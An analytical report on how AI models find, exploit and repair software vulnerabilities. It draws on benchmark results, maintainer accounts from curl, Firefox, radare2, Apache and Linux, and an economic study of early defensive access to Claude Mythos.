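Heldt and colleagues also gave some agents a hint about where in the source code the flaw was. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether information helps attack and repair equally. GPT-6 Sol attempted both roles with and without hints, twice in each environment. The team ran it through Daybreak Blue, a programme that OpenAI says has safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work.

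Hints raised the average repair score by 0.111 over nine matched pairs of runs and lowered the average attack score by 0.095 over seven. Both changes favour defenders, but each depends on the result of a single pair. Eight of the nine repair pairs tied, and the other rose from 0 to 1. Among the attack pairs, four tied, one rose by 0.667 and two fell by 0.667 each. If one of those two had tied, the average effect on attack would have been zero.

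It's also hard to see why knowing where a flaw is would make an attack harder. The fall is more likely due to chance or different settings, since the team found that some attack pairs did not use identical configurations.

The one repair that improved was GPT-6 Sol's in ENV-B. The model stopped the original exploit with or without the hint, but only the repair made with the hint also passed the other security tests while keeping the software working. Perhaps the model used the time it saved on searching to make a more thorough repair, though one pair of runs can't establish that.

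Across all the systems, hints raised repair scores by 0.111 in ENV-A and ENV-B and by 0.188 in ENV-D1. They made no difference in ENV-C and ENV-D0, where no system could produce a creditable repair, so locating the flaw was not the agents' only difficulty there.

Two larger tests, *CyberGym* and *BountyBench*, vary information more systematically, with four levels each, but only for the attacking side. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 memory errors from 188 projects. The agent has to produce an input that triggers a particular flaw, which a maintainer also needs to confirm a report.

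| | *CyberGym* | *BountyBench* |
|---|---|---|
| **Least** | The code | The code and the running system |
| **More** | Also a short description of the flaw | Also the general type of weakness |
| **More still** | Also a crash report showing where the program failed | Also the title of the original bug report |
| **Most** | Also the repair and the repaired code | The full bug report |

In *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of cases when it had only the code. Adding a description raised the rate to 9.4%, though the typical description had only 24 words and the typical program nearly 400,000 lines. Crash reports and repairs raised it much further.

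The last level simulates an attacker who studies a published patch before everyone has installed it. Rescorla worried about this risk, and at this level the patch did help a model attack.

Descriptions help partly because of how the test is scored. An agent that has only the code may find a real flaw, but it gets no credit unless that flaw is the one the researchers intended. The description identifies the intended flaw.

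Scores have risen sharply since 2025. The best original result was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a subset of 300 flaws, with the description supplied. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6% and Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In August the security company TrendAI announced a system more than 12 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5%, which puts it at about 97%. TrendAI credits the software around the model rather than the model itself, and says about 30% of its solutions used no language model.

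Strong systems score so high when given a description that these scores no longer distinguish between them. Their scores without a description are more useful.

In *BountyBench*, the flaws that the eight original agents found were worth $9,700 in total. When the agents knew the type of weakness, the total rose to $18,705. Unlike a description of a particular flaw, the type doesn't have to come from somebody who has already found the flaw. There are fewer than 1,000 recognised types, so an attacker or a defender could run the search once for each. Zhang and colleagues compare this to spending more computing time on the problem.

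Both benchmarks show that information helps an agent find and trigger flaws. Neither varies the information given for repairs in the same way, so they don't show whether it would help a maintainer's agent by the same factor.

### Finding the flaw is the slow part

A newer test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of which stages need that help. It included 920 tasks from 139 projects. In one version, an AI agent received an input that triggered the flaw, along with the resulting crash report, and only had to write the repair. In the other, it got only the code and the tools to build it, and had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and $10.

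| | Repair only | Triggered a flaw unaided | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| **Opus 4.6** | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |

When models had to trigger a flaw and then repair it, nearly all the failures happened before the repair. GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw in 67.9% of tasks and went on to produce a passing repair in 65.9% of all tasks. Removing the $10 spending limit raised the share of tasks Opus 4.6 completed from 37.9% to 62.6%.

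This seems to contradict the results from the private environments, where repair was often the harder job, but the tasks are very different. The typical official repair in *CyberGym-E2E* changed seven lines in one file, and agents doing the whole job could repair whichever flaw they found, which was probably an easier one. GPT-5.4 fixed the flaw the researchers had selected in only 22.2% of tasks. Shi and colleagues also found that a small fraction of passing patches only added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying mistake in place.

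Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. If legible code mainly speeds up that search, it could help both sides about equally with flaws like these. Any advantage for defenders would then have to come from the repair.

### Hints and legible code are different kinds of help

A hint differs from legibility, though both make code easier to work with, because a hint comes from someone who already knows about the flaw. It shows the reader where to look or what to look for, and is useless elsewhere in the program. A clear name or comment is in the code before anyone suspects a problem. It helps with every flaw that depends on the fact it records, without revealing whether there is one.

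`f3`, the unreadable version of the invoice function, shows the difference. Given a hint that its permission check is wrong, an attacker and a maintainer can both ignore the rest of the program. The attacker can confirm the mistake by observing what the program does. The maintainer still has to learn that 4 means billing staff and 2 means anyone who has logged in, which the hint doesn't include.

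The comment in the readable version specifies who should have access, so it helps with repairing the flaw as well as finding it. Legibility might therefore favour defenders more than hints do, at least for mistakes about permission, though this is an inference and not an experimental result.

None of these studies varies legibility while measuring both auditing and attack on the same software. Shi and colleagues compare ten security benchmarks by their size, realism and the stages they test, but not by how readable the code is. Anderson's cancellation still needs a test in which the same models find, exploit and repair flaws in readable and unreadable versions of one program. The test would need equal budgets, no hints, and permission mistakes as well as memory errors. It would also need to be far larger than nine pairs of runs, because even with 209 flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex's 6.7-point lead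 in repair was uncertain.

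## AI reviewers at work on real projects

Several software projects have published accounts of AI reviewers searching their code. Their maintainers judged the findings, which makes these accounts more realistic than most experiments. But nobody gave the reviewers readable and unreadable versions of the same program, so the accounts can't measure the effect of readability. They are more useful for showing which written information a reviewer relies on, and what happens when that information is wrong or the reviewer ignores it.

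### What AI reviewers compared curl's code with

curl, the data-transfer tool, has about 180,000 lines of C code and a history going back to 1996. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has described its experience with AI in blog posts including *A new breed of analyzers* (October 2025) and *ignore the slop* (2026).

In autumn 2025 two security researchers, Joshua Rogers and Stanislav Fort, sent curl lists totaling more than 400 suspected issues found with AI tools. curl's developers already ran several conventional checkers and dealt with every warning, so Stenberg was surprised that so much was left. Rogers's first list had over 200 items, and about 50 of them led to separate fixes. The rest included some false positives and many minor issues that the developers disagreed with or didn't think worth changing.

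In Stenberg's examples, the AI tool checks curl's code against other descriptions of what it should do. The comment above one function said that an input was optional, but the code would crash without it, so the developers corrected the comment. The tool also found that the code for Telnet, an old protocol for controlling remote computers, broke one of the protocol's rules. It reported that the code for a simple file-transfer protocol didn't check that data kept coming from the server it had first contacted. Stenberg says that AI tools also have extensive knowledge of other people's libraries, so they can detect when curl makes a bad assumption about one.

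Telnet's rules are public, and a model has probably seen them many times. They describe what curl's Telnet code should do, even if curl's own comments are poor. No public standard specifies who may download the invoice company's invoices. curl may therefore be an easier case than most business software, at least for this kind of flaw.

Comments sometimes misled the tool. Stenberg says it relies on them so heavily that an outdated one can cause it to report a problem that isn't there. The error was different in the experiments with misleading names, where models relied on the names and misread the code. An outdated comment can presumably cause both errors, but a maintainer will only hear about the false alarms. Nobody at curl has published a count of either.

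Much of what the AI tool found in curl may have had nothing to do with comments or protocols. Programmers can build curl for many combinations of operating systems and libraries, and a conventional checker examines only the combination it is given. The AI tool read all the source code without building it. Stenberg thinks this is one of the main reasons it found so much, because it checked code that hardly any other tool had examined.

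In May 2026 somebody with access to Claude Mythos used it to scan curl for the project. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already mentioned.

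All three were documented, but the scan still reported them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't explain whether the model overlooked the documentation or read it and disagreed. Either way, an AI reviewer may not take documentation into account.

The scan did make good use of curl's list of its own past vulnerabilities, searching for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. It found no memory errors, which the AI attributed partly to curl's own helper functions. Curl's text buffers have a maximum size, and its function for reading numbers requires the programmer to specify the largest acceptable value. These helpers resemble Google's restricted database library on a smaller scale, and they are private to curl, so a project can get this benefit without sharing code with anyone else. However, the explanation is the AI's own, and nobody has tested it.

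Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. But three earlier AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he acknowledged that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Within weeks, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, most of which must have come from other reports, so Mythos's short list wasn't good evidence that curl had few vulnerabilities left.

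### Writing down what doesn't count

Another test on curl at about the same time went better. *not a security issue* (2026) describes how a couple of AI scanners read the project's policy on reporting vulnerabilities and applied it when checking the code. The policy lists sixteen kinds of problem that curl doesn't treat as security issues, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. For instance, it excludes any attack that depends on tricking someone into running a harmful curl command, because an attacker who could do that could make the person run something much worse.

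One scanner found that a long enough list of form fields would crash curl, and built a test file to prove it. Because the crash required control of curl's settings or command line, which the policy excludes, the scanner filed it as an ordinary bug. The essay reports less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, but this is one person's impression of different projects, with no counts.

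The essay argues that the reasons in the policy matter as much as the list, because they let a reader handle cases that the list doesn't mention. It also suggests a rule for the mismatches between documentation and code that AI scanners constantly report. If a function fails differently than its documentation says, that is usually an ordinary bug. But if the documentation wrongly says that the function makes text safe to put on a web page, that is a vulnerability, because other programmers will have relied on that claim.

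A list of exclusions probably helps defenders more than attackers. It saves maintainers from checking reports they would reject anyway, while an attacker only cares whether an exploit works. A full threat model could help both sides, because it also describes what the project is meant to protect and which boundaries are supposed to hold.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes the closest thing to a test of this kind of documentation. The foundation hosts many open-source projects, and over three days in August 2026 it used Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of their repositories. Before the scan, the committees in charge of more than 180 repositories worked on threat models for their projects, setting out which components matter, what the software trusts by design and what is out of scope. The foundation's security team then checked that each model was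 correct and matched the code.

Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scanning without one. The foundation says this is because the AI spent less effort rediscovering design decisions the project had already documented. Maintainers also saved time because they could leave out findings that fell outside the model. In an earlier auditing system, the foundation found that information about a project's architecture, standards and deployment "drastically reduced false positives", though it gives no figures.

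The saving is encouraging, but the foundation doesn't say which repositories it compared or whether the cheaper scans found as many real flaws. A scan could be cheaper because it covered less. If a threat model wrongly lists some input as trustworthy, the AI reviewer may skip the code that needs attention, which is a good reason to have people check the threat model first.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* found that guidance files raised the cost of coding tasks, but a threat model records decisions that an agent may not be able to find in the code.

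### What Firefox already had

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and that Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. Both the model and the tooling changed, so the model alone may not explain the twelvefold increase.

After fixing the first bugs that Anthropic had sent, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing system for *fuzzing* Firefox, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. The AI reviewer could use this system to test its guesses. Engineers watched the first runs and adjusted the instructions, then started many copies at once, each searching a single file. Before trying Mythos Preview, Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 in this harness to find what it calls an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities.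 It also says that each better model improved the whole process, from finding bugs to explaining them, so the harness and the better models probably both mattered.

Besides the harness, Mozilla needed software to decide where to look, discard known issues, track the rest and get the fixes to users. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse a harness but not this wider pipeline, which depends on how Firefox's code works and how its developers work. Getting the pipeline right took many rounds of feedback from the engineers who received the reports. Tools and people therefore supplied some of the information a newcomer would want to find in Firefox's documentation.

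Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One of the bugs it has described was 15 years old and another was 20. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla says that Firefox has a modular design so that people can reason about whether it is correct. Mozilla uses this to argue that the number of bugs is finite and that AI won't uncover entirely new kinds. The argument may be right, but it isn't evidence that modular code was easier for the AI to review. Mozilla hasn't published separate bug counts for the more and less readable parts of the browser. Even those counts would be hard to interpret, because people and automated signals determined which files were searched.

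The evidence about design is better. Researchers had found ways out of Firefox's isolated processes by tampering with the templates that objects in its JavaScript code inherit from. Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts to escape by this route, and the change had blocked all of them. These logs are stronger evidence than a low bug count, which might only mean that nobody had looked. In Anderson's terms, the change lowered K for a whole class of flaws, however easy the code was to read.

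### One maintainer and 372 reports

radare2 is a toolkit for analysing machine code. It has more than a million lines of its own code, and one person, who writes as pancake, maintains most of it as a hobby. In October 2026 pancake signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models search open-source software. Two weeks later an email arrived with 372 reports.

Each report explained a suspected flaw in radare2 and how to reproduce it. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) found no false positives among them. Before these reports, pancake had used OpenAI's Daybreak programme on radare2 and fixed everything it turned up.

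pancake gives some of the credit to a prompt written for the scan with the help of GPT-6.1, which "helped a lot" in directing the model to obscure parts of the code. Much of the rest goes to Anthropic's private harness. It built radare2 with AddressSanitizer, ran it, wrote the inputs that triggered each flaw and verified the results. Since nobody ran the scan without the prompt, there is no way to tell how much it contributed.

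The proposed repairs were worse than the reports. They often fixed the symptom but not the cause, missed design decisions that affected the right solution, or overlooked similar bugs nearby. As pancake puts it, "A reproducer proves that something is wrong", but choosing a fix still requires understanding how the code is supposed to work.

This fits the idea that legibility helps defenders most when they repair code. But pancake doesn't report how many of the patches failed because they missed a design decision.

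Regularity also helped, because once a reviewer recognises a copied mistake, like the one Engler's team found in Linux, the other copies are easy to find. For each bug, pancake had an AI agent describe the underlying pattern and search part of the code for more examples. The original 372 bugs grew to about 1,500 findings, although these include duplicates and issues that would need a broader redesign.

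### Why the counts can't be compared

The radare2 scan produced about one report for every 2,700 lines of code, while the Mythos scan of curl claimed one vulnerability for every 35,600. Even if curl has clearer code, we can't tell whether legibility caused this thirteenfold difference, because almost everything else differed between the two scans.

| | curl | Firefox | radare2 |
|---|---|---|---|
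| **Result** | 5 claimed, 1 confirmed | 271 fixed | 372 reported |
| **Date** | May 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| **How the AI checked its findings** | Read the source code again | Ran test cases in Mozilla's harness | Ran test cases in Anthropic's harness |
| **Earlier AI searches** | Three tools, with 200–300 fixes | Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's Daybreak |
| **People making repairs** | A small team | More than 100 | One, with AI agents |

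The three projects also count different things. curl's team asked whether each finding broke a promise the project makes to its users. Mozilla generally rates memory errors by how the program crashes, not by whether an exploit works. pancake checked whether each reported problem was real. If curl's team had used either of the other standards, its count might have been higher.

A project's age could raise or lower the number of bugs a reviewer finds. Developers have had longer to remove bugs from old code, and the OpenBSD study found that fewer remained over time. But old programs also accumulate rarely used parts that nobody wants to work on. Age matters less than how thoroughly people have already searched the code. The order of the searches also matters, because the first good tool finds the easy bugs. If Mythos had been the first AI tool to search curl, it would surely have found more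 bugs in the same code.

### Guides for reviewing Linux patches

Linux developers have gone further than most in writing guidance for an AI reviewer. The Sashiko system reads and comments on changes that programmers propose on the public mailing lists for the kernel, the core of the operating system. It relies on a set of prompts that the developer Chris Mason began, some general and others written for a particular subsystem, such as memory management. Guides like these can record some of the conventions that Engler's team had to infer from the code.

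*The Sashiko patch-review system* gives the best-known measurement of AI review on real projects. Roman Gushchin, who announced Sashiko, tested it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, and it found 53%. He picked the bugs by their "Fixes:" tags, which developers add to a fix to identify the change that caused the problem.

That makes the result impressive, but it doesn't mean that Sashiko is a better reviewer than a person. The sample left out every bug that people had caught before the change went in, and Sashiko might have missed many of those. The 53% also doesn't measure false alarms. Most importantly for legibility, Gushchin's figure covers only the complete system. A second run with the same model and no subsystem guides would be needed to measure how much the guides contribute.

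Kernel developers disagree about whether Sashiko saves work. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute between Andrew Morton, who wanted to require Sashiko in reviews of memory management changes, and Lorenzo Stoakes, who thought it too noisy. Morton cited a success rate of about 60%. Stoakes replied that the figure counted reviews, not individual comments.

The share of reviews that identify a real bug can be much higher than the share of comments that do. If every review contains two comments, and each comment has a 37% chance of identifying a real bug, about 60% of reviews will identify at least one, but a developer will still have to read and reject 63% of the comments. The reviews in the analysis averaged 2.3 findings each, so a gap like this is possible.

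The analysis classified 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches by searching for typical phrases. About 72% concerned the proposed change itself, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% bugs that were already there. Those older bugs were concentrated in about a fifth of the reviews and made up 28% of the text there on average, so a programmer who had changed a few lines could receive a long explanation of bugs they hadn't introduced.

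Sashiko finds these older bugs because its instructions tell it to read the surrounding code. The same instruction helps it find interactions, which are probably the hardest problems for a human reviewer to notice. The analysis didn't check whether any of the findings were correct, so it can't settle the argument between Morton and Stoakes.

### The queue for human checking

Anthropic created OSS Scanner because its models were producing findings much faster than people could check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that six months of scanning had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and that people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), which covers all its work on open-source software, gives these totals for 2 November:

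| | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Candidates** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed by those firms** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087 |
| **Acknowledged by maintainers** | 3,635 |
| **Patched** | 629 |

In just under a month, the list of candidates grew by almost 9,000 and the number reviewed grew by a few hundred. The rows aren't a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review.

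The first row counts 37,966 candidates, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion, before anyone has checked it. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes the most severe findings, so the rate could differ for the rest.

The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model. The three documented shortcomings that curl rejected might have counted as successes on this measure. Stenberg reported in April that curl confirmed only 15% to 16% of the vulnerability reports it received, and the different ways of counting could explain some of the gap between that figure and Anthropic's. curl's figure also covers reports from everyone, whatever tools they used and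 however carefully they checked.

OSS Scanner skips the human review and sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an early test in which professional testers assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. The test included only findings that the scanner itself rated as serious, so it doesn't cover everything a maintainer might receive.

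Anthropic acknowledges that the reports can exaggerate a flaw's severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions. Maintainers can reduce this risk by telling the scanner what to test, which inputs could be malicious and how to rate severity. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of projects that do this with projects that don't, though it may now have the data for one.

In terms of Pesoli and colleagues' formula, OSS Scanner mainly changes who does the work of checking. A good report can make that work quick. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, as saying that an attached exploit lets an engineer verify a report right away. An exploit works well for a crash but less well for a permission mistake like the one in `download_invoice`, where documentation would probably save more time.

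Maintainers also have more work to do after checking a report. By mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each real vulnerability, Stenberg has to assess how serious it is, write a repair, work out when the flaw first appeared, publish an explanation and keep in touch with the person who reported it. Legible code should make it easier to write the repair and trace the flaw's history, but it won't help much with the correspondence. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which rules out many of the projects with the least help.

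Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's reports by 2 November. The share should rise, because many of the reports were recent and patching takes time. In the meantime, anyone else with a capable model can search the same public code.

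## What vulnerability records show after defenders got the tools first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work without releasing the model to the public. Many partners had by then been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations without naming them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

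Economists usually struggle to measure a new tool's effects because the firms that adopt it tend to differ from those that don't. Here the supplier, Anthropic, decided who could have the tool. Its terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models, so some large software makers could never join Project Glasswing. Other firms could, including IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

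### How the comparison works

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used this split to study the effects of early access. Most publicly disclosed vulnerabilities get an entry in an international list called CVE, which records the date, the product and often who found the flaw. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, combined all 176,384 CVE entries published between January 2024 and October 2026 with 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.

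The main comparison is between 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. It covers the six months before the launch and the six months after. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares growth in the two groups. If disclosures triple at a firm with access and grow by half at a firm without it, the method credits access with a doubling. In simplified form, Mosk's equation is

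log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × access

where N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms.

Adding 1 to N avoids taking the logarithm of zero but understates growth at small firms. If every firm's disclosures doubled, a firm going from 30 to 60 would show a bigger change on this scale than one going from one to two. Most of the Chinese firms are tiny, so this could exaggerate the effect of access. But a second method that works directly with the counts gives a tripling, so the doubling isn't an artefact of the formula. The second method gives more weight to the biggest firms, whose disclosures grew the most. Google went from 70 disclosures a month before the launch to 671 from June to September.

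### Was it the model?

The method assumes that disclosures in the two groups would have grown by the same proportion without Glasswing. Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups in the months before access, and no effect when testing a pretend launch date a year earlier.

China's disclosure rules are a more specific worry. Vendors there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If officials had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and made the other group look better. Chinese disclosures instead rose from 157 to 193 a month. The share published by independent organisations, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, barely changed. Officials could still have held back flaws that never reached any public database.

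Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the estimated effect of Mythos access fell from about 120% to 63%. Some of the February jump may be due to Mythos, because the launch partners were already using it in March.

A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives an increase of about 40%. The comparison stops in May, before the June expansion, so it misses the months with the most disclosures. At least one of the 26 firms, the internet company Cloudflare, also had access. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, as a Glasswing partner, had found 2,000 bugs. Cloudflare published no CVE entries in April or May, which shows how far disclosures can lag behind what a firm knows.

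The other possible explanation for the doubling is higher spending. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 2,500 serious disclosures from 21 large organisations in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Mosk's data can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a bigger search. That may not matter much for who wins the race, but it means the doubling is the effect of the whole programme, not of the model alone.

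### What the firms found, and how fast they fixed it

High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws weren't trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled, which is almost as large an increase as for flaws that a crash or a crafted input can reveal. The invoice flaw is one that no automatic test can confirm, so AI-assisted searches evidently aren't limited to memory errors.

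Disclosures of flaws the firms had known about for more than three months stayed flat, while those of flaws found more recently rose sharply, so the firms were not simply publishing a backlog. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm per month to 32.

Repairs do not appear to have slowed, by the available measures. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. Across 658 such flaws, the Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing them relative to other vendors, and a slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely. The teams behind Debian, Ubuntu and other versions of Linux also passed on fixes as quickly as before.

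But a flaw has to be fixed or disclosed before it enters these records. Anthropic said in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Pesoli and colleagues had expected flaws to pile up like this once finding them took little effort. The flaws that reached the records did so at the usual speed, but the backlog may have grown a great deal.

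### Where the outside researchers went

Large vendors pay outsiders who report flaws, and those outsiders had no access to Mythos. Mosk tracked 7,237 of them who were credited with reporting at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had worked only on Chinese code. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

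The drop is smaller than the percentages suggest. For someone who had mostly worked on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. But total outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024. Some of these newcomers presumably used public AI models, though Mosk doesn't measure that.

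Still, experienced searchers seem to have moved to places where they had less competition. That would spread some of the benefit to firms without the model. It also suggests that AI and human searchers were looking for some of the same flaws, which Rescorla had assumed would be rare.

### Fewer attacks, or just more disclosures?

Disclosures also inform attackers, as Rescorla warned. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an older study in which attacks on some flaws increased up to 100,000-fold after the flaws became public. Doubling the number of disclosures could therefore have helped attackers.

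Mosk checked this using two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The table shows the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited before the launch, and how that share changed relative to each comparison group. A *zero-day* here is a flaw that attackers were already exploiting when it became public.

| | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms elsewhere |
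|---|---|---|
| **Exploited within one month** | 1.4%, down 0.9 points | 1.6%, down 0.6 points (could be chance) |
| **Exploited within three months** | 1.7%, down 0.8 points (could be chance) | 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
| **Zero-days** | 1.2%, down 0.8 points | 1.4%, down 0.9 points |

The zero-day share fell by about 70% in one comparison and 60% in the other. Mosk calls the decline in exploitation "suggestive rather than established", partly because only 13 firms have access. The Chinese comparison rests on especially little data, since attackers had exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'.

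A falling share also doesn't mean fewer attacks. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws a month and attackers use two of them. If AI helps the firm disclose 200 and attackers still use two, the share halves but the number of exploited flaws stays the same. This is roughly what happened at the Glasswing firms, which disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

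The zero-day share was almost bound to fall, because many zero-days are discovered when somebody notices an attack, while a flaw that a model finds by reading code usually hasn't been used in one. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, the *number* of zero-days should eventually fall too. It hasn't yet, but attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch, and with about four a month, even a large drop would be hard to see.

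Attacks didn't visibly rise with disclosures. A system that predicts exploitation scored the extra flaws as high as earlier ones. Published exploit code, much of it from researchers demonstrating a flaw, grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had more flaws and exploit code to work with but don't seem to have used more, perhaps because they can only run so many campaigns and pick the most profitable flaws.

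The evidence is weakest for attacks that began after disclosure, where it would be most useful. Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. That holds for all flaws exploited within three months, but for attacks that began after disclosure, the margin of error runs from a fall of about three quarters to almost a tripling. Only five of the Glasswing flaws disclosed after the launch had their first known attack in the 90 days after disclosure, too few to say much about speed.

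### Are attackers getting faster?

Other 2026 figures are often quoted as proof that attackers are winning, but they differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a median of zero days, down from 771 in 2018. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning attacks began a week before the patch.

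The negative average is a warning, but it predates Glasswing. It was already minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few long secret campaigns can also skew an average. One flaw that attackers used for 312 days before its patch would offset 44 flaws that they first used a week after their patches.

The zero-day median covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited by July 2026. A flaw disclosed in 2018 had eight years to be included, while one disclosed in January 2026 had six months. If the figures group flaws by year of disclosure, recent medians will be short regardless of what attackers do. *Certifying Ghosts* also cautions that the data don't show that AI is the cause.

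Garrity's data come from the security company VulnCheck. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps explain the shorter median:

| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **By the day of publication** | 29% | 23% |
| **1 to 31 days later** | 9% | 15% |
| **32 to 365 days later** | 26% | 32% |
| **More than a year later** | 36% | 30% |

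The share that attackers used within the first month hardly changed, going from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were over a year old. A large increase in disclosures could cause that by itself, since attackers would have more newly disclosed flaws to choose from.

The second row is more worrying. It counts flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, and there were 75 in six months of 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Defenders may have published some flaws just before attackers exploited them, which would move cases from the first row to the second. Attackers may also be turning disclosures into exploits faster. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations. The drop in the first row is less impressive than it looks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024, so 2025 may just have been a bad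 year.

Garrity thinks the alarm about AI goes beyond what the evidence supports. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous half-year while disclosures rose by 45%, and attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, about the usual rate. But those figures end in June, and in September Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found the number of exploitations had almost doubled. An increase across all software is compatible with Mosk's result, because his result concerns 13 firms that had unusual help.

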